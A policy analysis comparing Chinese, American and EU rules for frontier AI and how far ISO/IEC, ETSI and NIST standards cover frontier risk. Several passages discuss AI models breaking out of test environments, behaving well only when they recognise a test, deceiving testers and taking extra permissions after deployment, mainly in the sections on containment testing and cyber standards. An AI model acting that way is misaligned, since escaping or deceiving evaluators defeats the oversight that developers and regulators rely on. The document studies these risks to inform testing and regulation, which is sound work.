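The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through companies' choices. It happens when a company wants access to the European market and finds it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe.

Frontier models fit this pattern only in part. A developer usually releases the same model worldwide, so tests it runs for the EU also cover the version that Americans and Indians use. Other duties are easy to confine to Europe. Developers send incident reports to the AI Office and national authorities in the EU, and they can launch a model elsewhere first. Meta withheld a version of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, although that dispute was mainly about data protection.

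There is some direct evidence that others copy the Code. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies' safety frameworks that draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter (METR, 2025). Any developer can use the template, including one that sells nothing in Europe, but its existence doesn't prove that companies changed their conduct.

American companies have also influenced the EU's Code. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks with capability thresholds in 2023, almost two years before the Code appeared. The Code defines best practice as what leading developers accept, and its list of four risks takes account of "international approaches". When an American company's framework resembles the Code, the shared content may therefore have come from American companies. The EU added outside evaluation with few exceptions, fixed reporting deadlines and, since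 August 2026, a regulator that can fine a company for falling short.

The US government has not followed the EU. CAISI's remit includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation, and Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Yet most large American developers signed the Code, which suggests that Washington's objections mattered less to them than access to the European market, or than the fact that the duties apply whether or not they sign. Formal proceedings would be a much stronger test of this than signing was.

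American policy has affected enforcement more directly. Export controls are meant to keep technology from adversaries, but AFP reported that US export control orders also made the EU, an ally, wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model for safety. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

Chinese developers' compliance is harder to judge. They have the same duties as American companies if their models carry systemic risk. The Commission has sent questions to some of them but has not published their names or answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they comply. Recalling a model, the Commission's strongest power, would also do little against their open models.

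On frontier risk, China's requirements show no clear European influence. TC260's new material on loss of control drew on reports of models' behaviour and imposed no duties. Virkkunen predicts that countries that resist regulating AI will soon return to regulation because of the danger of serious incidents. If she is right, they will do so more because of the incidents than because of the EU's example.

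The EU's strict rules have probably led the large American developers to promise more, without changing what the US and Chinese governments require. There is little sign that they weakened either the developers' promises or the governments' requirements. Competition has put more visible pressure on the EU's own rules, through lobbying before the Omnibus, but that law postponed rules for high-risk systems, while the duties for systemic risk took effect on schedule.

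## Where the Chinese, American and European requirements agree and differ

China, the United States and the EU name most of the same dangers from frontier AI, but they ask very different things of developers. The table grades their current texts on the five-level scale. Each cell shows the strictest level a power's texts reach on the subject and whom the text binds. "Systemic-risk developers" are companies whose models carry systemic risk under the AI Act.

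| Subject | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | Named; companies that register a service | Process required; large developers, under California law | Process required; systemic-risk developers |
| Cyberattack capability | Named; companies that register a service | Test specified, but classified; developers who volunteer | Process required; systemic-risk developers |
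| Loss of control | Process required; developers of agents, under a 2026 policy | Process required; large developers, under California law | Process required; systemic-risk developers |
| Manipulation | Pass mark set, for content labels only; services that generate or distribute content | Absent from federal policy and California's frontier law | Process required; systemic-risk developers |
| Political content | Pass mark set; companies that register a service | Process required; companies selling language models to federal agencies | Absent |
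| Discrimination and rights | Pass mark set; companies that register a service | Test specified; New York City employers that use hiring software | Process required; developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| Open-weight release | Named; nobody | Absent | Process required; systemic-risk developers, whether their models are open or closed |
| Incident reporting | Process required; network operators, for cybersecurity incidents | Process required; frontier developers, under California law | Process required; systemic-risk developers |

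American requirements depend heavily on state and city law. Faveri and colleagues found in October 2025 that no federal law applied to language models or agents, and federal testing of frontier models mostly relies on companies' consent. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk from weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027.

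Congress could override these state laws. In March 2026 David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, complained of a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" (Yao and Lin, 2026, *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). He said the next step was to work with Congress on a federal law.

The American rule on political content comes from an order that Trump signed in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't restrict which models companies sell to other customers.

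### Weapons, discrimination and open models

All three powers warn that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. In its standard, China asks companies only to "pay close attention" to the danger. California and the EU make large developers assess the risk and explain how they do it, but let them choose their own thresholds. In the EU, the AI Office can enforce these duties.

Chinese developers may be under more pressure than the table suggests. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 3.0 of TC260's framework is guidance, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that a group led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology added frontier risk to an existing voluntary industry pledge in July 2025. The academy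 planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the framework or the pledge changes what companies do.

The levels are most misleading in the discrimination row. China has the highest level because TC260's 90 percent pass mark covers discrimination, but that mark applies to all 31 risks combined, so a model can pass while doing badly on discrimination.

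New York City requires an independent audit of hiring software no more than a year before an employer uses it. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish the ratio, but the city sets no minimum for using the software. Colorado's law, which xAI is challenging in court, instead requires developers to use "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination.

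Rivalry explains little of this row, since domestic politics accounts for the Chinese and American entries and late standards for the EU's postponed date.

The three differ on open-weight release, because a government that restricted it alone would lose users to its rivals. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. The EU comes closest to that rule, since a company that follows the Code of Practice may not release a model with unacceptable risk. China only describes the danger of open release, and American federal policy has no clause on it.

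On 31 July 2026 a spokesman for China's economic planning agency announced that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, according to a weekly from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. At the same briefing, he presented this as an achievement and promised faster work on an AI law. The weekly also reports that 37 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM, had formed an alliance for open and secure AI. If rivalry is keeping safety requirements weak anywhere in the table, it is most likely in this row, although no public document shows an official rejecting a stricter rule for that reason.

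### One open model in three markets

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU threshold. It publishes the weights and runs a chatbot on the model in Europe, the United States and China.

The company has the most work to do in Europe. It must notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, write the technical, copyright and training-data documents the Act requires, and test the model for systemic risks. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it also assesses the risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, brings in outside evaluators, sends the AI Office a report on the model, and reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. METR offers its template for a company safety framework in Simplified Chinese as well as English and French, but warns that nobody has reviewed it for legal compliance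 with the Code.

In the United States the company has no comparable duty to test the model or report on it, because California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company could volunteer for federal testing, though that seems unlikely. It couldn't stop CAISI from downloading the weights, testing the model and publishing the results, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models.

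But if training took 2 × 10^26 operations and the company earned $600 million a year, it would have to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, release a report on the model when it launches, and notify California's emergency services office of a critical safety incident within 15 days. The deadline would be 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

In China the company must test the model with 1,000 questions on the 31 risks, run the two refusal tests, check samples of its training data, keep the question bank up to date and label what the chatbot generates. These duties apply to offering a chatbot, so if the company only published the weights, they would probably fall to whoever ran a service on the model. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report a serious breach within four hours,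 but a model deceiving its testers would not count as a breach.

At 3 × 10^25 operations, the company has to test whether its model helps with weapons only in Europe. The 1,000 answers it checks for China would do little to satisfy the EU's AI Office, and a biology evaluation done for Europe wouldn't help it register in China.

A containment test is the most likely to serve all three markets. Evaluators give the model an ordinary task in an isolated computer environment, deliberately leave a few weaknesses in the isolation, and count how often the model breaks out. This fits the EU's duty to assess loss of control and could form part of a Californian framework. China could write it into the mandatory standard on agents listed in its approved plan as *Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications*. The test would also be easier to share than the alternatives. Detailed weapons questions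 could help a terrorist, and the NSA's cyber benchmark is classified, but a fake office network with a badly configured server reveals little sensitive information. The United States and China both need such a test, because models from each have reportedly broken out of test environments.

If the model never breaks out in 300 runs, the evaluators could be fairly confident that it breaks out less than once in 100 runs. A model that broke out 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of 300 clean runs. To show with the same confidence that the model breaks out less than once in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 clean runs.

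The containment test has a serious weakness, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test, as in the cases TC260 describes. Evaluators can make the environment look more like normal work, but they can't be sure that the model didn't recognise the test. With an open-weight model, they would also need to test a copy without its safeguards, since users can remove them.

### How far the powers converge

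A GCSP opinion piece of July 2026 makes the strongest public claim of agreement. It argues that the major powers recognise the same four catastrophic risks as the EU's Code, and that they roughly agree on which models need scrutiny, on testing them before release, and on reporting serious incidents afterwards.

Chinese and Western experts mostly agree on the risks of AI. In April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a joint statement in London warning that groups with limited technical skill might be able to use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). In May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Brian Tse, who runs the research group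 Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how to frame and rank them, as The Standard reported.

The requirements do differ on manipulation. The EU requires developers to assess it and China's framework includes it, but US federal policy no longer covers misleading content, except propaganda in Chinese models. Experts still disagree about misuse by terrorists and criminals. A March 2026 report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, written after talks with the Brookings Institution, devotes a chapter to that risk and to differences in how people perceive it.

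The GCSP article's other points are weaker. One is the claim that governments are converging on a training threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations. The EU, the only one of the three with binding duties across all four risks, starts at 10^25, so the hypothetical model above would fall outside the proposed band but still be subject to every European duty. The article also places a tier of TC260's framework near 10^26, but the grading factors that SESEC lists for version 2.0 include no compute figure.

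On testing, the article groups a Shanghai laboratory's own policy with a voluntary American scheme for cyber capabilities and the EU's legal duties. Each involves some testing before release, but they have no test in common, and the article concedes that "shared anxiety is not a policy." It also refers to Chinese frameworks that "require rapid reporting of serious incidents", although TC260's framework is not binding.

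Others argue that the shared vocabulary hides a deeper disagreement. OhmyNews's commentator thinks Americans fear that technology will escape human control, while Beijing fears that it will escape the order of state and society. Version 3.0 of the framework lists cognitive warfare and the loss of cultural diversity among the risks. Guo and Zhang's study of word networks also supports this view. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, coded documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that the EU emphasises rights, the United States the market and China the state.

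These differences matter less for the gravest harms than the critics suggest. The OhmyNews commentator accepts that China's list contains all the catastrophic risks that worry Americans, and the extra items do not alter those risks. Du's general pattern is also a poor guide to frontier risk. Binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the references to regulatory approaches in Du's Chinese texts, yet China's most detailed account of weapons misuse and loss of control is in a non-binding framework. The critics have a stronger case about duties, because developers in the three markets can read nearly the same warning and be required to do completely different work.

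The three agree much less on how to test. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one common test, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The EU also leaves the choice of evaluation largely to the company. Chinese officials want to combine companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. One of them admitted in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular professional testing of safeguards was still missing. All three are therefore moving towards some mixture of self-assessment and outside checking, which would let them use a common test but doesn't supply one.

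A US standard could narrow the gap a little. In June 2026 INCITS, the American committee on AI standards, asked for experts to help write one on frontier risk management, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). It would be a national standard, and it isn't clear from the request whether it will specify any tests.

The three powers have not agreed on what result is acceptable, and none has published its own limit for weapons knowledge, cyberattacks or loss of control. China's 90 percent mark concerns other harms. Europe and California let companies set their own limits, and most companies haven't set clear ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no explanation of how to measure them.

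### What joint test results would add

Joint tests would be the best evidence of whether the powers can agree on more than the list of dangers. Open-weight models make such tests easier, because laboratories can all download the same file without a company's permission. The United States and Britain tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but no Chinese institute took part.

Suppose American, European and Chinese laboratories each ran the containment test 300 times on the same model, and it broke out 4, 5 and 16 times respectively. The Chinese laboratory's rate would be 5.3 percent, against 1.5 percent for the other two combined. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,000 comparisons, so the laboratories would have to look for a difference in method. Perhaps the Chinese laboratory gave the model more time or more tools. The laboratories could then specify the conditions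 and repeat the test, which is how a procedure becomes precise enough for a standard.

Matching results would remove one excuse for having no common limit. At present a government can decline to set one because it doesn't trust the measurement or because it doesn't want to hold back its own companies, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies. If all three laboratories found that a model broke out in 1.5 percent of runs, the governments would still have to decide whether that was too many.

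## How much formal international standards say about frontier risk

If American, European and Chinese laboratories agreed on how to run a test, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 would be the obvious committee to write down the method, because experts from all three powers already sit on it. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), which covers the year to September 2025, lists 40 published documents, 61 active projects and more than 800 experts. Seventeen of the projects were new, on subjects such as AI incidents, human-machine teaming, AI in finance and the risks of generative AI.

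The plan describes no project on weapons, AI-led cyberattacks or loss of control. The working group on computational approaches, which has a Chinese convener, put a "potential AGI related topic" on its list for five or more years ahead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.)

### Grading the main texts

| Text | Type | General safety content | Frontier risk | Who has to comply |
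|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, managing AI in an organisation (2023) | Requirements | Process required | Absent by name, though the duty to consider misuse reaches it | Organisations that want or have promised a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management (2023) | Guidance | Named | Probably absent | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42005, AI impact assessment (2025) | Guidance | Named | None in ISO's description | Nobody |
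| ISO/IEC 22440 series, functional safety (in draft) | Requirements, with guidance | Process required, for AI in safety-related functions | Outside its scope | Nobody yet |

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison from the University of Oxford, its advice to organisations includes deciding how to measure likelihood and consequences, considering how several risks might combine, and collecting public information about similar systems on the market. This advice is sensible for any AI system, but nothing in it would prompt a developer to think about nerve agents. The Alibaba-led proposal on generative AI also noted that ISO/IEC 23894 lists no sources of risk specific to generative AI, according to the copy held by the Bureau of Indian Standards.

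ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), helps organisations assess how an AI system and its foreseeable uses could affect individuals, groups or society. It is guidance, so a developer could follow it without considering weapons risks.

The 22440 series is the second functional safety project, after SC 42's technical report. BSI, Britain's national standards body, lists the uses it covers, including AI inside a safety function, such as a camera that stops a robot arm when somebody steps too close, and conventional devices that keep an AI system safe, such as a mechanical stop on an AI-driven crane.

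A mechanical stop resembles the circuit breakers that TC260 recommends to guard against loss of control, and it works regardless of what the software does. But the series deals with equipment whose failure could hurt people. A chatbot that gives a terrorist accurate instructions has not failed in that sense, and a model that escapes over a network has no machinery for a mechanical stop to halt.

The comment period on Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. SC 42 planned joint ballots on the series with an IEC committee and Europe's JTC 21.

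### What a certified company must do about a dangerous model

If a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tests a new model and finds that it gives usable answers to 12 percent of difficult questions about growing a pathogen, the standard's clauses set out what the company has to do next. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged.

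The company's management system may not cover the model at all, because each organisation sets the boundaries of its own system after considering its legal duties and what customers, regulators and others require of it. A developer could certify its customer chatbot and leave out its research models. An auditor might question that choice, but no clause forbids it.

If the system does cover the model, the company must assess and document how the model's intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals and societies. Using the model for help with a pathogen surely counts as foreseeable misuse, since AI companies have warned about it. A certified developer that never considered it would violate the standard, even though neither the main clauses nor the list of controls mentions weapons.

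The company then estimates the likelihood and consequences of the misuse and compares the result with risk criteria it writes itself. If it accepts anything below 15 percent, it can release the model, but if its limit is 10 percent, it has to choose safeguards and compare them with 38 controls in an annex. It may leave out any of these controls if it explains why.

Suppose a filter brings the figure down to 11 percent, still above the company's limit. The standard requires designated managers to approve any remaining risk, but it doesn't stop them from approving this one. An auditor would check that they had approved it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the company could not release a model whose risk it had judged unacceptable.

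If somebody later used the model in an attack, the standard would require the company to have a plan for telling its users, correct whatever went wrong in its own procedures, and work out whom else it had to inform. The standard sets no deadline for any of this.

A note in the standard lets an organisation use the definition of risk in ISO and IEC's safety guide, which is based on the probability and severity of harm. A frontier developer that adopted this definition would be much closer to what the AI Act requires, but the standard leaves that choice to the developer too.

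ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations set their own limits mostly because it uses a common structure, with identical core text, that also governs standards for quality and information security. Organisations set their own objectives under those standards too. As a result, a Chinese company and a European one could hold the same certificate with opposite criteria on political speech, but the drafters did not introduce most of this freedom as a compromise between rivals.

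### Company frameworks compared with standards

Ziosi and colleagues made the most detailed study of what AI companies' practices could add to formal standards. They compared the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, chosen because they were among the oldest, with ISO/IEC 23894, the safety guide, a standard for medical devices and ISO's general guidance on risk management. At each stage of risk management, they looked for elements that appeared in one set of documents but not the other.

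| Stage | Stronger in the standards | Stronger in the company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Top managers answer for risk, a separate body oversees them, and both have enough resources | Named officers or committees, channels for reporting incidents, testing by outsiders |
| Limits | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences | Thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with weapons |
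| Finding risks | A broad search that records what nobody knows | A fixed list of extreme risks |
| Analysis | Several methods, plus a check that existing safeguards work | Tests of the model itself, with early warning signs that trigger deeper ones |
| Decision | Repeated comparison with the criteria, before and after safeguards | Set consequences, such as stopping development |

The companies' thresholds are specific but poorly explained. If a company has a level four for weapons and a level four for AI research, readers can't tell whether the two are equally dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues found Anthropic among the clearest because it says it loosely modelled its levels on the American biosafety levels for laboratories. But the companies' frameworks seldom connect a capability to the likelihood of harm.

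The standards lack some basic protections. Neither ISO's general guidance nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers reporting serious incidents, and risk-management standards rarely mention testing by outsiders. SC 42's new project on AI incidents could fill the gap in incident reporting.

Most of the study's recommendations need no scientific advance. A committee could already require developers to justify their thresholds, decide in advance how they will respond to each result, and say when outside experts must take part. The recommendation to turn test scores into estimates of real-world harm is harder to meet, because nobody knows how many attacks would follow if a model's score rose from 10 to 20 percent.

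The comparison examines only documents, so it can't show whether companies follow them. It also includes no Chinese company. Several of its authors work for organisations that promote or develop standards, which may make them more hopeful about standards than other observers.

According to the 2026 survey of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues, formal standards contain little about frontier risk partly because most AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, were written mainly for narrow systems, before general-purpose models became widespread. Risk management normally begins with a product's intended use. A developer can describe the intended use of software that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer has never thought of.

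The survey also cautions that a stage with few open problems may be one that researchers have barely explored. Its finding that none of the seven problems in setting scope and objectives stems from a lack of scientific consensus is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### ISO/IEC 42119-8

The most relevant project in SC 42 is a method for testing generative AI. Singapore proposed it, and SC 42 discussed it at its 17th plenary, held in Singapore, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. More than 35 national bodies were expected to attend, including those of the United States, China, Britain, France and Germany. The method is part of a testing series from a group that SC 42 shares with the software-engineering committee. Both of the group's conveners are British.

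The business plan had assigned the number 42119-8 to a document, at least five years away, on testing systems that keep learning. Singapore's project got the number instead, so members seem willing to change their plans when generative AI needs attention.

The proposal in BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers benchmarking, which scores a model against a fixed set of questions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It argues that testers now use inconsistent methods and that model developers increasingly want common ones. It describes how to plan tests, interpret results and document them.

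The document would leave out quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This matters most for rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help once in every 100 attempts, a team that tries 20 prompts has about an 80% chance of seeing no failures, while a team that tries 300 has about a 5% chance. Both teams could follow the document and report that the model had passed. The finished text would therefore probably reach "process required" on the five-level scale for safety testing in general, but not "test specified".

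The proposed standard may cover little about frontier risk. The proposal lists false statements, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data, and mentions "potential for misuse" only in general terms. It covers only systems that take text and return text. An agent that breaks out of its test environment does more than return text, so the containment tests that all three powers need would probably fall outside the standard's scope.

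BSI published the proposal to collect comments, and it contains no objections. Singapore made the omissions before any national body had replied. They could still reflect a guess about what Washington or Beijing would accept, but the proposal gives a technical reason for avoiding fixed targets in red teaming, which depends on testers' ingenuity and changes as they learn about the model. A minimum number of prompts might also encourage testers to stop when they reached it.

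The project includes allied methods despite the rivalry. The proposal draws on joint tests that a network of AI safety institutes ran in November 2024 and February 2025, and on testing software that is free to download. China does not belong to that network, but its experts can help turn the network's practices into an international document through SC 42.

In June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* still listed the project as a technical specification at stage 20.00, which is for newly registered work. A companion document, Part 7, will give guidance on red teaming for any kind of AI. It reached the same stage on 15 April 2025, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*.

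A preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications is at an earlier stage. Its title is broad enough to include frontier risk, but members have agreed only to study the subject and have not yet agreed a scope that could be graded. The business plan doesn't mention the item, so it probably began after September 2025.

### The American project on frontier risk

INCITS 594, the American project announced in June 2026, is the only one of these efforts whose stated subject is frontier risk. ANSI gives its title as *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI* and mentions advanced cyber and biological threats, but doesn't name the proposer or record any objections.

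The companies that build frontier models support the project. Chris Meserole endorsed it in the announcement. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. He was also due to chair a session on the project in Denver in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI also invited academics, government and civil society to join the drafting.

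The word "framework" and the aim of covering the whole risk management process suggest that the text will tell companies what steps to take but let them set their own risk limits. If so, companies that already have safety frameworks could comply with few changes. Smaller developers would benefit more, because they could use a ready-made procedure.

INCITS also prepares American positions for SC 42, so its experts could later offer the finished text as an international proposal.

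### Who should write frontier standards

Formal standards bodies have a much wider membership than any alternative. In September 2025, SC 42 had 75 national bodies as participants or observers, about a third of them from developing countries. A company's framework covers only its own models, and the company can rewrite it at any time. Auditors, contracts and trade law also refer to international standards, so a clause on weapons in ISO/IEC 42001 would reach companies in countries with no AI law.

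The main objection to putting detailed tests of frontier models in formal standards is that the tests might be obsolete by the time they reach approval. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which puts the review of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2028, and a project that began at the end of 2026 could take until the end of 2029 to reach the approval stage. Secrecy is the other problem, since a committee with experts from dozens of countries can't draft real test questions about making a pathogen.

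Government institutes can update a test quickly and keep the questions private. But each institute answers to one government, and Chinese developers have little reason to trust CAISI's private tests. Laws can force companies to comply, as Article 55 of the AI Act does. But legislators rarely know enough to write a test, which is why the EU needed a Code of Practice.

SC 42 should probably set the duties and leave the tests to the institutes, in line with Roberts and Ziosi's preference for faster bodies on technical detail. It could adopt a clause such as: "The developer shall assess whether the model could help a user make biological or chemical weapons. Before testing, the developer shall set the result at which it will withhold the model. Evaluators it does not employ shall run the test." The clause contains nothing secret and does not depend on unsettled science. Developers could still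 choose lenient limits, so governments that wanted a common limit would have to set it by law.

### Disagreement or missing methods

The main texts do not mention weapons, although all three powers recognise the danger and a committee could name it without any scientific method. The documents' age and purpose explain this omission better than disagreement among the powers or a lack of scientific methods. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 were written mostly with narrow systems in mind and for any organisation to use.

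SC 42 has written about subjects on which the powers' rules differ. Its 2024 specification on bias covers systems that classify things or predict numbers, which researchers had studied for years. It leaves out chatbots, whose open-ended answers are harder to score. The level of detail in the committee's documents has tracked the available methods more closely than it has tracked political agreement.

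Missing methods again explain the lack of quantities in tests better than rivalry does. The proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 gives no quantities for any kind of failure, including toxic language and false statements, which have little to do with national security. If rivalry were the cause, the proposal should be vaguer about cyberattacks and weapons than about harmless mistakes, but it is equally general about everything.

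Secrecy is harder to separate from rivalry, because classifying a test hides it from Beijing as well as from terrorists. The proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 contains no request for governments to share classified tests, so it isn't evidence that any government has refused.

An American proposal based on INCITS 594 would be a clearer test. A committee in which China has a vote would have frontier risk before it, and the comments from national bodies would show whether Chinese members objected to the risks the proposal covered, its requirements or the companies that helped write it.

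## Whether cybersecurity standards are displacing safety standards

While SC 42 has barely started on frontier risk, committees that specialise in cybersecurity have been publishing standards on AI. If rival governments find it easier to talk about security than about safety, security standards might be taking the place of safety standards. The word "security" can refer to three different jobs, though:

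- protecting an AI system from attackers, who might steal it, corrupt its training data or hijack it
- limiting the use of AI in attacks, for example by stopping a chatbot from writing malware
- preventing harm from a model that nobody has tampered with, such as one that deceives its developers

Most of the new standards only protect AI systems. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which wrote the text behind the main European standard, chose this scope openly. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, from May 2024, covered cyber risks to AI, including frontier AI, but left out wider safety issues and the cyber risks that AI creates for others.

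### A stolen model and a deceptive one

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has several clauses that help guard against the theft of a company's most capable model's weights. The company must keep an inventory of its models and data, control access to them, protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk, and maintain a tested plan for incidents.

The company must also guard the connection between customers' software and the model, for example by limiting the number of requests, because a competitor can imitate a model by collecting its answers. If the competitor needs ten million answers and the limit is 1,000 a day, one account would take about 27 years, but 1,000 accounts would take ten days. The code reaches "process required" on the five-level scale because it lets the company set the limit.

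Even if nobody attacks the company, the model might have learned to behave well during tests and take extra permissions afterwards. The clauses on theft wouldn't help, because nobody has stolen the model. Security testers could easily miss the problem, because they mainly look for ways an outsider could make the model misbehave.

Some of the code's clauses would still limit the damage. The code limits an AI system to the permissions it needs on other systems and requires developers to separate the environments where they build and adjust models. Its principle on monitoring a system's behaviour might also reveal the extra permissions. But none of its 13 principles is about deception, so a developer could comply without ever testing for it.

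The code covers misuse by customers even less. It only recommends that developers and operators tell users which uses are prohibited, which is unlikely to deter a criminal who wants malware.

### The main texts and their status

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, quickly took up the British code. DSIT published the code on 31 January 2025, and ETSI completed a technical specification on the same subject on 15 April. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is 15 pages long and defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. In December ETSI released its successor, the European Standard EN 304 223, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). The standard has 13 principles across five phases, from design to the disposal of the model.

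The European Standard gives developers no presumption of compliance with EU law. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. That could change. Britain's 2018 code for internet-connected consumer products was also voluntary, and Parliament later passed a product security law that built on it.

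SC 27, the ISO and IEC committee on information security, started work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022 and published it in October 2026. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's guide, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what a model reads. It has about a page on each attack's consequences and how to detect and counter it. The title of the 2025 draft, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), included the word "guidance". The word was gone by the final draft of June 2026, but the standard still only gives guidance.

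NIST has adapted its existing security documents to AI. In August 2025 it published a concept paper on control overlays, which select and adjust controls from its general security catalogue for uses such as AI assistants and agents. Federal agencies already have to use that catalogue, so the overlays could become mandatory for them without a new law. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

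China's main text is TC260's generative AI standard. Its official title begins "Cybersecurity technology", as do the titles of TC260's standards on training data, data annotation and labels for AI-generated content. So a Chinese "cybersecurity" standard can set a pass mark for tests of whether a model gives discriminatory or political answers.

| Text | Stage | Protecting AI from attack | Limiting attacks that use AI | Harm from a model nobody attacked |
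|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, December 2025 | Process required | Named at most | Process required for system failures; nothing specific on deception |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Named | Absent | Absent |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025 | Process required, for agencies that have to use them | Outside their main purpose | Outside their main purpose |
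| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Named | Named | Outside its main purpose |
| TC260's GB/T 45654 | National standard, April 2025 | Process required | Named at most | Pass mark set for content; deception named at most |

The Cyber AI Profile is the only text in the table that has attacks using AI as a main subject, and it mostly covers what defenders should do. A hospital could follow it to prepare for AI-written phishing emails, but the profile doesn't make the developer of the model that wrote them responsible.

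### Counting the projects

If security standards were displacing safety standards, we would expect committees to have started more security projects and fewer safety projects since 2024. ANSI explains that ISO, IEC and ITU publish a joint monthly list of new work items, which allows a rough check.

The count covers ISO projects on the lists, including joint projects with IEC, if their title mentions AI or they belong to SC 42. It includes each project once, however many lists it appears on. A security project protects AI systems from attack. A safety project deals with harm from an AI system's own behaviour or from its misuse.

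ISO's April 2026 list has more than 100 entries, four of which concern AI. Two are about assessing whether AI systems conform to requirements, one is about teams of people and machines, and one is about transport services. ISO's July list also has four AI projects. One is repeated from April, and the others cover precision medicine, audio coding and the display of product data. None of the seven AI projects on the two lists is about AI security or AI safety.

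Two months out of nearly three years can't show a trend. If ISO started AI security projects at random, at an average of 1.5 a month, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in two months. Finding none in these two months therefore makes a much higher rate unlikely, but ISO could still be starting more than a dozen a year. Titles are also a poor guide to content. The project on human-machine teams, for example, could include safety requirements. ISO's fuller records of its new work items are password-protected.

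A list of projects named in committee papers and catalogues covers a longer period, including work active at ISO, IEC or ITU at any point since January 2024. Each series appears as one project.

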